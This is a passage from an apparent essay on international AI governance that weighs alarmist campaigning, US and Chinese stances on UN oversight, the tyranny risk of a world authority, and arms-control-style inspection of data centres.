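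Some campaigners reply that careful warnings would achieve nothing. Acheson thought that citizens had ten minutes a day for foreign affairs, and a head of government may have less for AI. The blunt statement of 2023 came before the Bletchley summit. Coxon's resignation posts contained no data, but they reached far more people than will ever read an evaluator's report. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the number of governments that raised AI in the UN General Assembly's general debate also rose in four years from a handful to 128 of 194, or about two-thirds.

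Alarm seems to get a subject discussed, but there is much less sign that it gets governments to accept terms. The most specific result so far came from trade talks, where officials were discussing accidents and misunderstandings, in a month when the American president was mocking fears of extinction. Campaigners can be careful and still alarm people, for example by plainly stating a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and giving their reasons. The main thing they give up is the claim to be certain.

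### Whether international control would be worse

Kratsios wrote in September that the United States was committed to dialogue on AI but rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. According to CSIS, the Trump administration expects international bodies to burden companies and spread Chinese influence. This position is partly self-interested, since the leading country has the most to lose from common rules. China's support for the UN is just as self-interested. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes Beijing calling the UN the main channel for governing AI, and CSIS thinks China sees that as a way to weaken American leadership.

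A more serious version of the objection is that an authority able to stop anyone on earth from training a powerful model would need to watch every large data centre, and whoever controlled the authority would control the technology. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government could make tyranny last much longer, because its subjects would have no freer and richer neighbours to compare themselves with. Bengio named the concentration of power as one of the three great dangers of AI, alongside misuse and loss of control, so the people who fear AI most have reason to take the objection seriously.

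The objection does not apply to a telephone line and applies only weakly to shared tests. It applies mainly to limits on development, and even those would not need a world authority if the two leading countries inspected each other. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket-motor plant in Utah, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, and both could measure whatever came out. From the gate, a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside.
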